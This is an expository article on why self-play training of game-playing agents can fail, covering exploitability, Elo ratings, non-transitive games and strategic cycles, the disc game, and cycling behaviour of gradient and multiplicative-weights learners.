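# Why self-play can fail to produce robust agents: non-transitivity, strategic cycles, forgetting and blind spots

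## Self-play and the argument that it should make an agent robust

Self-play trains a computer program to play a competitive game by having it play against copies of itself. The program starts with little or no skill and plays many games, choosing the moves for both sides, while a learning algorithm makes the moves that led to wins more likely. Nobody has to write down expert knowledge or collect master games. Arthur Samuel used the idea in a checkers program in 1959. Gerald Tesauro of IBM used it in the early 1990s to build the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and DeepMind used it to build AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in 2017.

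Self-play always gives the learner an opponent of its own strength, so its games stay close, and a program that keeps beating its own last version ought to end up very hard to beat. Often it does, but agents trained this way have also lost to their own older versions and to much weaker opponents whose style of play never came up in training. The game theory needed to explain these losses is simple enough to show with rock-paper-scissors.

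### Strategies, best responses and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player wins the other loses. It is also symmetric, since both players have the same choices and the same rewards. Write f(a, b) for the average payoff to a player who uses strategy a against strategy b. Then f(a, b) = −f(b, a), and it follows that any strategy scores exactly 0 on average against itself. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, the payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

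| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A strategy is a complete rule for playing a game. In chess, it must give a move for every position that could arise. Reinforcement-learning researchers, who train programs by trial, error and reward, call this rule a policy, usually when a trained neural network supplies it. A pure strategy makes a definite choice every time, such as "always rock". A mixed strategy picks among pure strategies at random with set probabilities, such as rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%.

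A best response to a strategy is one that scores as much as possible against it. Against always rock, the best response is always paper, which scores 1 per game. Against the 40/30/30 mixture, rock beats scissors 30% of the time and loses to paper 30% of the time, so it averages 0. Paper beats rock 40% of the time and loses to scissors 30% of the time, so it averages 0.1. Scissors averages −0.1. Always paper is again the best response, but it gains only about ten points over a hundred games.

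*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a Nash equilibrium as a situation in which no player can benefit by changing strategy alone. With two players, this means that each strategy is a best response to the other. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each option a third of the time. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. On average, rock then earns s − p, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. These payoffs add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and that option wins on average. They are all zero only when r = p = s.

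John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, a payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can stop them from exceeding. In a symmetric game the value is 0. An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that value against any opponent, and *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a learning algorithm for several board and card games, describes it as "perfect defence". But it may not exploit a weak opponent. For example, playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability wins nothing on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every game.

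Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. For a symmetric game the formula is short:

exploitability(b) = max over a of f(a, b)

The exploitability of b is what a best response wins on average against it. Always playing rock has exploitability 1, the worst possible, as does every other pure strategy in rock-paper-scissors. The 40/30/30 mixture has exploitability 0.1, and the even mixture has 0. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that a learning method that can express only deterministic policies therefore cannot reach low exploitability in such a game, however long it runs.

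Most real games give one side an advantage, as moving first does in Go. The general formula, which Rudolph and colleagues share with the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), therefore lets the best responder take each seat half of the time:

exploitability(b) = ½ × [max over a of J(a, b) − min over a of J(b, a)]

Here J(x, y) is the average payoff to the first player when x plays first and y plays second. In a symmetric game the two terms are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the formula reduces to the shorter one. Averaging over who moves first matters in games like Dark Hex on a three-by-three board, a connection game in which players cannot see each other's pieces and the first player can force a win. A perfect policy loses every game when it moves second against a perfect opponent, but its exploitability is still zero because of the averaging.

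Computing exploitability exactly requires a pass through the whole game to find a best response. Rudolph and colleagues did this for five games in which a player can face between about 6 and 27 million distinguishable situations, with each calculation taking 30 to 90 seconds. Chess and Go are far too large for this method. Researchers can instead freeze the agent and train a second program to beat it, since playing against a frozen opponent is a single-player learning problem. The amount the second program wins is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If it wins nothing, there may still be a winning reply that it failed to find.

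### One step of self-play

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) presents self-play as a simple loop. The algorithm holds the current agent fixed as the opponent, searches for a modified agent that does better against it, makes that the current agent, and repeats. The search can use reinforcement learning, evolution or any other method that works. When the only opponent is the latest version of the agent, researchers call the procedure naive or vanilla self-play.

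*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how AlphaZero carries out this loop. A neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A tree search uses these outputs to explore the most promising continuations and returns new move probabilities. AlphaZero picks moves for both sides from these probabilities until the game ends in a loss (−1), a draw (0) or a win (+1). Training then adjusts the network's parameters to bring its estimate closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to those of the search. The updated network plays the next games. The search normally chooses better moves than the network alone, so each round of training moves the network towards somewhat stronger play.

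Self-play worked so well partly because of the games themselves. TD-Gammon came within one point of former world champion Bill Robertie over 40 games. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) gives much of the credit to the dice, which push the learner into a wide range of positions even when it plays only itself. Chess and Go have no dice, so AlphaZero's designers added random noise to its move choices during training. In all three games, both players see the whole board, so neither needs to bluff or hide a choice. Balduzzi and colleagues add that self-play suits games in which a single rating per player predicts results fairly well. In such games, an agent learns most from a closely matched opponent, because it gets almost no signal about how to improve when it already wins nearly every game.

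### Three premises

The informal case for self-play appears as a question in the thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021): "if we keep improving, surely we will end up with an optimal policy?" The thesis answers no. The reasoning behind the question needs three premises:

1. Each new version beats the one before it.
2. A version that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones.
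3. A version that beats every opponent it met in training also beats the opponents it never met.

The first two assumptions imply that the final version beats all its predecessors. The third extends this to all other opponents. If all three hold, no opponent can profit from playing the final agent, so its exploitability is zero.

The safest of these assumptions is that each version beats the last, because training aims at this directly and some designers have checked it. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, generated its training games with the best player so far, and replaced that player only when a newer one won at least 55% of games against it. AlphaZero dropped the check and always used its latest network. An unreliable check can do harm, as Pollack and Blair found in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* with a very simple backgammon learner. They added random noise to a champion network's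 parameters, played the altered copy against the champion, and kept the copy if it won more than half of a small number of games. The networks improved quickly and then became mediocre, since a few lucky rolls could let a worse player replace the champion. They fixed this by moving the champion only 5% of the way towards a successful challenger and requiring larger majorities as training went on. After that, their best players won about 45% of games against a strong public program that Tesauro had trained on human expert preferences.

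Balduzzi and colleagues argue that self-play implicitly assumes that an agent that beats its latest version will also beat all the earlier ones. This assumption can fail because the game is non-transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors loses to rock. It can also fail because of forgetting, a problem with the learner rather than the game. A network that adjusts to its newest opponent may lose the ability to beat an older one, even when a single policy could beat both.

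An agent trained by self-play can fail against unfamiliar opponents if it has blind spots. When some way of playing never comes up in training, nothing corrects the agent's bad replies to it. Opponents have exploited such blind spots to beat Go programs that were stronger than any human. Pollack and Blair warned in the 1990s that a self-taught player could keep playing the same kinds of games and never visit parts of the game where another program or a human expert could beat it.

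The same conclusion can be reached without the three premises. If each step of training finds an exact best response to the latest version, and the process eventually stops changing, then the final policy is a best response to itself. Every policy scores 0 against itself in a symmetric game, so no opponent can score more than 0 against the final policy, and it is unexploitable. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* proves the corresponding result for games with two different seats.

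Both assumptions are strong. In rock-paper-scissors, exact best responses cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without ever settling. Each version beats the one before it by the largest possible margin, yet each has exploitability 1. The thesis also constructs a small game with no hidden information in which the sequence alternates forever between two policies per player. Real training does not compute exact best responses. When a neural network stops improving against itself, its developers know only that their training method found no better reply. The agent may be close to unbeatable, or it may have reached what Pollack and Blair call a "mediocre stable state", in which the two copies have stopped testing each other.

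### Average strength and worst-case strength

Developers usually track progress with a rating, most often the Elo system from chess. It gives each player a number r and assumes that the probability of a beating b depends only on the difference:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r_a − r_b)))

The constant α is positive and sets the scale. The ratings come from results within some set of players. Silver and colleagues computed the ratings in AlphaZero's training curves from evaluation games played at one second per move. Such a rating summarises a player's average performance against the opponents in the set, whereas exploitability depends on the opponent that does best against the player, whether or not anyone has faced that opponent yet.

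In rock-paper-scissors, a player can have a high average score and still be highly exploitable. Suppose 60% of a club's members always play rock, 20% always play paper and 20% always play scissors. A newcomer who always plays paper gains 0.6 from the rock players and loses 0.2 to the scissors players, so it averages 0.4 per game and tops the club's table. A player who mixes the three moves evenly averages 0. Yet the newcomer's exploitability is 1, while the even mixture's is 0. If most of the rock players switch to scissors, the newcomer drops to the bottom without changing how it plays.

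If an agent's rating comes from games against its own earlier versions or a handful of well-known programs, a rising rating is good evidence of progress against players like those. It cannot show that the agent will beat unfamiliar opponents, because the sample includes none.

Worst-case performance is also only one part of playing strength. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. The two are equally exploitable, but the first is clearly the better player. Still, exploitability and head-to-head results often agree. In experiments by Rudolph and colleagues, the learning methods that produced the least exploitable policies generally won the head-to-head matches too. The researchers report that in complex games, policies with low but non-zero exploitability tend to win reliably.

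The gap matters most when an opponent looks for it. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, in 100-game matches starting from each of the 12 most popular human openings. AlphaZero won convincingly from all of them, which they took as a sign that it had mastered a wide spectrum of chess. This is a broader test than a single rating, but Stockfish was trying to play good chess. A best response would steer towards positions that AlphaZero handled badly, whereas Stockfish had no information about AlphaZero's habits and did not try to find such positions.

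## Non-transitive games

A game is non-transitive when it contains a strategic cycle, a set of policies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic. Most competitive games combine cycles with ordinary differences in skill, and a short calculation separates the two.

### Transitive, monotonic and cyclic games

In everyday use, a game is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Balduzzi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also fixes the size of each win. In their sense a game is transitive if each policy a has a rating r(a) and every payoff is a difference of ratings:

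f(a, b) = r(a) − r(b)

Suppose the payoff in a game is the difference between the two players' ratings. If A beats B by 0.2 and B beats C by 0.3, then A beats C by 0.5. A learner can raise its payoff against any opponent only by raising its own rating, so it can train against a single fixed opponent and still improve against everyone.

Few real games can be transitive in this sense when payoffs run from −1 to 1. If each of eleven players beat the next by 0.2, the top player would have to beat the bottom one by 2, twice the largest possible payoff. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore also define monotonic games, in which the payoff is an increasing function of the rating difference. In the Elo model, the best-known example, widening an already large rating gap hardly changes the expected result because victory is already almost certain. Monotonic games still have no cycles, because the higher-rated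 player always has the advantage.

Cyclic games are the opposite extreme from transitive games. Each policy's payoffs average to zero over the whole set of policies, so a policy that gains against some opponents must lose just as much to others. In rock-paper-scissors, each row of the payoff table adds up to zero, so all three moves have the same average result and a rating based on averages can't be used to predict who will win.

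### Splitting a game into two parts

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. To find the transitive part, take each policy's mean payoff against the whole set, itself included, and use it as the rating:

r(a) = mean over b of f(a, b)

Subtracting the rating differences from the payoffs leaves the cyclic part:

c(a, b) = f(a, b) − [r(a) − r(b)]

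c is cyclic because its average over all b is zero. In that average, the mean of f(a, b) is r(a), which cancels the −r(a) and leaves only the mean of all the ratings. That mean is zero because each payoff f(a, b) cancels with f(b, a) = −f(a, b). Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) prove in *The Network HHD* that, for a finite set of competitors, this is the only way to split f into two such parts.

Take three agents with f(A, B) = 0.5, f(B, C) = 0.5 and f(A, C) = 0.1. A's mean payoff is (0 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.2. B loses 0.5 to A and wins 0.5 from C, so its mean is 0, and C's is −0.2. The split is then:

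| Pairing | Payoff | Rating difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B against C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C against A | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 0.3, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The full game still has a clear ranking, since A beats both of the others and B beats C. But the cyclic part is larger than the ratings part by the usual measure, the sum of squared payoffs. The cycle contributes 0.27 of the total of 0.51, and the ratings contribute 0.24.

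A game can therefore have a large cyclic part without containing a strategic cycle, though a large cyclic part does show that results depend heavily on the pairing. B beats C by much more than A does, so a learner that trained only against C would prefer B to A, and would then lose to A. Self-play with exact best responses handles this game well. Starting from C, it moves to B, then to A, and stays there. If A lost to C by 0.1 instead of winning by 0.1, the cyclic part would grow only from 0.3 to 0.37, but C would become the best response to A, and the process would never settle.

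The split also depends on which policies are in the set. If two more copies of C are added, A's mean payoff becomes 0.16 and B's becomes 0.2, so B now has the higher rating, although A still beats it as heavily as before. Elo ratings have the same weakness. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone can inflate an agent's rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats. With only rock and paper in the set, even rock-paper-scissors looks transitive, because paper always beats rock.

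Larger groups leave much more room for cycles. When m agents all play each other, the ratings have m − 1 independent numbers and the cyclic part has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2. For three agents the cyclic part is a single number, which is why 0.3 appears in every row above. For 100 agents the counts are 99 and 4,851. Strang and colleagues show that the actual amount of cyclic competition depends on how closely a player's result against one opponent matches its result against another. If the same skills decide every pairing, the cyclic part is small.

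### Payoffs or log-odds

The decomposition works with any score that changes sign when the players swap places. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and there are no draws, the expected score is 2P − 1, where P is the probability of winning. Rating systems usually use the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), which is 0 for an even match, 1.10 for a 75% chance of winning and 2.20 for a 90% chance. Both scores meet the condition, but they can give different cyclic parts for the same results.

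With three agents, the cyclic part is one third of the sum around the loop, [f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A)]/3. In each row of the next table A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so the ranking never changes:

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Cyclic part in payoffs | Cyclic part in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 0.07 | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 90% | 0 | −0.17 |
| 75% | 75% | 55% | 0.30 | 0.67 |
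| 99% | 99% | 51% | 0.65 | 3.05 |

The results in the top row fit the Elo model exactly, so their log-odds add up (1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20), but their payoffs have a small cyclic part. With 70% in place of 75%, the payoffs add up and the log-odds do not. A small cyclic part may therefore come only from the choice of scale. A, B and C from the worked example, shown in the third row, have a large cyclic part on either scale, making up 53% of the squared total in payoffs and 54% in log-odds. Strang and colleagues give the bottom row as an example of a game that has a consistent ranking but is far from additive.

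Log-odds and payoffs each have advantages. Strang and colleagues show that the log-odds have no cyclic part exactly when nobody can profit by betting on loops of results. This requires every loop, such as "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A", to be as likely as its reverse. In the top row, both have a probability of about 5.6%. But log-odds are infinite when one side always wins, and they exaggerate differences that are hard to measure. Raising a 99% chance of winning to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds and only 0.018 to the payoff, and a match of 100 games could easily miss the change. Payoffs are the natural choice for questions about robustness because exploitability is itself an average payoff.

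### Does a bad Elo fit mean that a game has cycles?

Elo ratings can fail for two reasons. A game may have cycles, which no single rating can represent, or it may have a consistent ranking of players but win log-odds that are not additive. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Elo* that many real games are largely of the second kind, "transitive, not additive".

In their example, player 1 narrowly beats players 2 and 3, and player 2 easily beats player 3. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of games against each opponent, and player 2 wins 95% against player 3. Player 1 then averages 55%, while player 2 averages (45% + 95%)/2 = 70%. When all pairs play equally often, Elo orders players by their average results, so it ranks player 2 first and wrongly predicts that player 2 will usually beat player 1.

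Bertrand and colleagues repair this by giving each player two numbers, a strength s and a consistency k. The log-odds of i beating j become

k_i × k_j × (s_i − s_j)

As long as every k is positive, the stronger player is the favourite. A player with a high k reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while a low k moves every result towards 50%. Strengths of 2.94, 1.47 and 0 with consistencies of 0.07, 2 and 1 reproduce the three-player example almost exactly. Player 1 is the strongest and by far the least consistent.

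The researchers then fitted this model to human games, including 4.7 million chess games between strong players on the website Lichess. Once they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the fitted model ranked every chess player consistently. Results for the strategy video game StarCraft II were less transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 meetings, though Bertrand and colleagues still class the game as mostly transitive. The filter leaves few pairs, all of them strong players, so the results provide little evidence about cycles among weaker or more unusual styles.

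Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested Elo's formula on eight sets of results, including chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble and votes comparing chatbots. They estimated ratings from half of the games and added them as extra inputs to an Elo-type model of the other half. If Elo's formula were exact, the extra inputs would not improve the model. The inputs improved it in six of the data sets, and a modified test rejected the formula in the other two.

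Even so, Elo often predicted new results better than richer models that can represent cycles. In tennis its average prediction error was 0.624, against 0.637 for a model with several numbers per player and 0.682 for one that tracks each pair separately. Guessing 50% every time gives 0.693. The 7,245 players form about 26 million pairs but played only 190,230 matches, so most pairs never met and a detailed model has far too little data to learn from. Among 27 types of deck in the card game Hearthstone, with about 4,600 games each, the models that can represent cycles did slightly better than Elo.

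How well Elo predicts results is therefore weak evidence of whether cycles exist. Counting cycles directly can also mislead. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) reports that 12.4% of the head-to-head triangles it examined in men's professional tennis were cyclic, and 13.9% in women's. But if three equally good players each play one another once, luck alone produces a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25% of the time. Strang and colleagues warn that uncertainty in the data is easily mistaken for real cycles, and that filling in missing results at random exaggerates them. Cycles are easier to detect among computer players, because researchers can run as many games as they need between every pair.

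### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use a simple cyclic game with infinitely many policies. Each policy is a point in a disc centred on (0, 0), and the payoff to v = (v1, v2) against w = (w1, w2) is

f(v, w) = v1w2 − v2w1

This equals the distance of v from the centre, times the distance of w, times the sine of the angle from v anticlockwise to w. So a point beats every point less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every point less than half a turn clockwise. At any given distance from the centre, it wins by the largest margin against the point a quarter turn anticlockwise. It draws with points on the same line through the centre. By symmetry, its wins and losses cancel over the whole disc, so the game is cyclic.

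Rock-paper-scissors sits inside it. Place the three moves at equal distances from the centre, a third of a turn apart:

- rock at (1.075, 0)
- scissors at (−0.537, 0.931)
- paper at (−0.537, −0.931)

Rock's payoff against scissors is 1.075 × 0.931 − 0 × (−0.537) = 1. Scissors beats paper and paper beats rock by the same amount. Moving the points closer to the centre makes the favourite win less often. Mixing the three moves equally corresponds to the centre, which is their average and draws with every other point.

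In a disc of radius 1, a policy's exploitability is its distance from the centre, since the best reply is the point on the rim a quarter turn clockwise. Only the centre is unexploitable. Self-play can cycle because of how the learner moves through the disc in search of the centre.

The same formula can describe a game with a clear ranking. If every policy has a second coordinate of 1, the payoff reduces to v1 − w1, a difference of ratings. Bertrand and colleagues prove that there is a cycle if the centre lies inside the smallest convex shape containing all the players' points, and a consistent ranking if it lies outside. In the worked example, A, B and C can be placed at (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−1, 0.1), and the lower edge of their triangle passes 0.05 above the centre. If A loses to C by 0.1 instead of winning by 0.1, C moves to (−1, −0.1), the edge drops below the centre, and the three form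 a cycle.

In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) add that the payoffs around a loop sum to twice the area it encloses. The triangle's area is 0.45, so the sum is 0.9, and the cyclic part is a third of that, 0.3. When all the points lie on one line, the area is zero and the game is transitive in the strict sense. More complicated games need more than one disc, but any payoff table for a symmetric zero-sum game is a sum of disc games, each with its own pair of coordinates per player. Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one disc in their version of this sum can be transitive.

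### Perfect and hidden information

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which both players can see everything that has happened. Every finite two-player zero-sum game of this kind has an optimal policy that never randomises. The proof works backwards from the end. One move before the end, the player to move can compare the possible results and choose the best, which gives that position a value. The player one move earlier can then compare those values, and so on back to the start. If the game uses dice, the value of a position before a roll is the average over the possible rolls. A policy that always picks a move with the best value does not lose on average to any opponent, provided it plays each side equally often, even if the opponent knows the policy in advance.

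Each member of a strategic cycle loses to another member, so no cycle can include an optimal policy. Every cycle in chess or Go therefore consists of imperfect players. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the second player sees the first player's choice before replying, "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" still form a cycle. But a player who answers each choice with the move that beats it wins every game when playing second, so it breaks even overall even if it loses every game when playing first.

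Such cycles also arise between strong programs. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues examined results between versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, and Zen, an older program. One version relied on AlphaGo's value network, which estimates who is winning, and another relied on its policy network, which suggests moves. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings. An optimal Go player would not have lost to any of the three on average, but the backwards proof gives no practical way to find that player on a full-sized board.

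Balduzzi and colleagues note that cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as rock-paper-scissors, poker and StarCraft. Simultaneous moves are a kind of hidden information, because neither player sees the other's choice before moving. In these games, the best strategy may need to be random.

A tiny version of poker shows why. Two players each put one chip in the pot. The first player privately sees a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and may bet one more chip. The second player must then match the bet or give up the pot. If there is no bet, the card decides who takes the pot. The first player should always bet with a winning card, but must choose how often to bluff with a losing one. If the first player never bluffs, the second player can hold the first to breaking even on average by giving up after every bet. If the first player always bluffs,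 the second player can do the same by matching every bet. Bluffing with exactly one losing card in three earns the first player an average of a third of a chip per hand, however the second player responds.

As in rock-paper-scissors, the safe mixture does not exploit a weak opponent. Always betting would win a full chip per hand against someone who never matches a bet. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) face the same trade-off in *Game Arena*, where language models play poker against each other. They instruct the models to play the game-theoretically optimal strategy by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits.

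## Why learning goes round in circles

A strategic cycle is a property of a game, while cycling describes a learner that keeps returning to policies like its earlier ones. The two often occur together, as when a learner plays exact best responses in rock-paper-scissors. But a learner can also converge in a game that contains a strategic cycle, or cycle in a game that has none.

### Cycles without cycling, and cycling without cycles

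If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat each of the other three by a wider margin than they beat one another, rock, paper and scissors would still form a strategic cycle. But a learner that started with rock would switch to the fourth move, because it is the best response to rock, and stay there, because nothing beats it.

Learning can also go round in circles in a transitive game. Suppose a policy is a single number x with rating −x², and the payoff is the difference between the two players' ratings. The best policy is 0. A learner that follows the slope of its payoff with step size s moves from x to x − 2sx. With s = 0.1, x shrinks by a fifth at every step and soon comes close to 0. With s = 1, a learner that starts at 0.5 jumps between 0.5 and −0.5 forever. A neural network can also drift back to an old policy because it has forgotten how to beat that policy. A training run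 that revisits old policies is therefore weak evidence that the game is non-transitive.

### Gradient self-play in the disc game

Switching to an exact best response changes a strategy in one large jump, but neural networks learn in small steps, usually by following an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the payoff fastest. The disc game shows the effect of such steps in a purely cyclic game.

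In that game the payoff to v against w is v1w2 − v2w1. Raising v1 slightly adds w2 times the change to the payoff, and raising v2 subtracts w1 times the change, so the gradient is (w2, −w1). In self-play the opponent is a copy of the learner, so the learner also stands at w. One step of size s takes it to

new w = (w1 + s·w2, w2 − s·w1)

The arrow (w2, −w1) is as long as w and at right angles to it, because w1w2 − w2w1 = 0. It points clockwise around the disc, and no part of it points towards the centre, where the equilibrium lies. The learner moves sideways, and since it moves along a straight line and not along the circle, it also ends up slightly further out. Its new squared distance from the centre is

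(w1 + s·w2)² + (w2 − s·w1)² = (1 + s²)(w1² + w2²)

The cross terms cancel, so every step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + s². The angle of each turn has tangent s, which gives these figures:

| Step size s | Turn per step | Steps per full turn | Growth in distance per full turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 14 | 4.5 times |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 63 | 1.37 times |
| 0.01 | 0.57° | 628 | 1.03 times |

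Smaller steps slow the outward drift but never reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the learner moves in a perfect circle.

With s = 0.1, each version beats the 31 versions before it, which are all less than half a turn behind. It loses to the 32 before those, beats the 31 before those, and so on back to the start of training. If the learner starts at a distance of 0.1 from the centre of a disc of radius 1, it reaches the rim after 463 steps, or a little over seven turns. By then its exploitability has risen from 0.1 to 1, the worst possible, although every version beat the one before it. The margin of those wins also grew, from 0.001 to 0.1 per game, because the margin is s times the squared distance from the centre. The learner can't move beyond the rim, so it circles there indefinitely.

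A small change to the learner reverses the drift. In an optimistic update, the learner uses twice the latest gradient minus the previous one, rather than the latest gradient alone, which amounts to guessing where the opponent is heading. In the disc game with s = 0.1, the optimistic learner's distance from the centre shrinks by about 0.5% per step, as fast as the plain learner's grows. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) extended earlier results of this kind to learners that must choose among probability mixtures, as players of rock-paper-scissors do. The game is as cyclic as before, so the circling comes partly from the learning rule.

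### The same motion in larger games

Any symmetric zero-sum game is a sum of disc games, so the circling also occurs in games with many strategies. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that a standard model of learning in these games behaves like coupled oscillators, with one rotation per disc and rotations that affect one another.

That model is the continuous form of a rule called multiplicative weights. The learner holds a probability for each pure strategy. After each round it multiplies every probability by e^(ε × payoff), where the payoff is what that strategy would have earned and ε is the learning rate. It then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. As ε shrinks towards zero, the rule becomes the replicator dynamics, a continuous process that biologists use to describe natural selection.

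When a learner plays itself at rock-paper-scissors under the smooth process, the probability of each move grows at a percentage rate equal to that move's payoff. The three payoffs always add up to zero, so the growth rates cancel and the product of the three probabilities never changes. A learner that starts at 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors has a product of 0.036, so it can never reach the even mixture, whose product is 0.037. Instead, paper's share rises to 40%, then scissors', then rock's again, and each falls to about 27% in between. The learner's exploitability stays near 0.1 throughout.

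With a learning rate above zero, the product of the three probabilities falls at every step. Multiplying the probabilities by their exponentials leaves the product unchanged, but they then add up to slightly more than 1, because the exponential curve bends upwards. Dividing by that total so that they add up to 1 again lowers all three, which lowers the product. As the product falls, the mixture moves away from the even one towards the edge, where at least one move has a probability close to zero. Near the even mixture, the motion is the same as in the disc game with a step size of about 0.58ε.

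Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that this circular motion occurs under a family of learning rules. Each learner keeps a running total of what each pure strategy would have earned, and plays the mixture that maximises the weighted average of these totals minus a penalty for concentrating on a few strategies. One choice of penalty gives multiplicative weights, and another gives a form of gradient learning. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every pure strategy, and learning runs in continuous time, then from almost every starting point the players' strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. This holds even when the two players use different penalties.

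The proof rests on two facts. First, the payoff of each of a player's strategies depends only on what the opponent does. If the axes measure differences between the strategies' running totals, a cloud of starting points therefore keeps its volume as learning proceeds and cannot shrink to a single point. Second, a measure of distance from the equilibrium stays constant. Its rate of change is what the two players earn together, minus what their equilibrium strategies would earn together against the same opponents. The players' own earnings cancel because the game is zero-sum. When the equilibrium uses every pure strategy, the equilibrium earnings also cancel, because each equilibrium strategy earns the value of the game against any opponent. The constant distance keeps the learning process within bounds, and Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a flow which preserves volume and stays within bounds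 keeps returning to its starting region.

When no equilibrium uses every strategy, the learner makes some progress at first, as its probabilities for strategies that appear in no equilibrium fall to zero, but it then circles among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that such a learner can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure, which they call a "fairly restrictive requirement". Rock-paper-scissors with the unbeatable fourth move meets this requirement.

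The outward drift seen in the disc game is also general among real algorithms, which take steps of finite size. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that multiplicative weights moves away from any equilibrium that uses every strategy and towards the boundary, where some probabilities vanish. This holds even if players have different learning rates or the rates decrease over time. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, reached a similar result for any constant learning rate in networks of players. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) extends the finding to almost all zero-sum games, showing that learners do not stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium, although some researchers had expected the step-by-step rule to behave like its smooth counterpart.

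Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, added that the motion is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Their example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. If many pairs of players start with almost identical preferences, the range in how strongly they prefer heads grows exponentially with time. With step size ε, the gap between two such learners doubles within on the order of 1/ε² steps. The disc game has the same scaling. With a step size of s = 0.1, the distance between two nearby learners doubles about every 139 steps, and halving the step size roughly quadruples that time.

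All these theorems assume that each player knows the exact payoff of every pure strategy. A network learning Go has only noisy results from a sample of games, and a change to its parameters alters its play in many positions at once. The theorems therefore cannot establish that a particular training run will cycle. They do show that two learners who both keep improving need not settle at an equilibrium, even when they know the exact payoffs and have only three moves.

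### The average policy and the last one

The average of all the policies these learners have played does converge to the equilibrium, which is why textbooks often describe such methods as converging.

Regret is how much higher a learner's average payoff would have been if it had always played the best single strategy in hindsight. In self-play on a symmetric game, the learner's own payoff is 0 in every round, so its regret is the average payoff the best fixed strategy would have had against its past versions. This is also the exploitability of the average policy, which picks one past version at random. Any method that drives regret to zero therefore produces an average policy that nobody can exploit, whatever the latest version does.

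In the rock-paper-scissors example, the logarithm of each probability grows at a rate equal to its move's payoff. The total payoff that paper would have earned so far is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its starting probability. Paper starts at 30% and never goes above 40%, so this total never exceeds ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, however long the process runs. Scissors has the same limit, and rock can never earn a positive total. As the run gets longer, the averages of these totals over time approach zero. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that regret falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the elapsed time in all their continuous games, even though the learners never stop circling. With finite steps, the current policy drifts outwards, but *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* proves that in one case the average policy still converges exactly with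 a learning rate that never shrinks.

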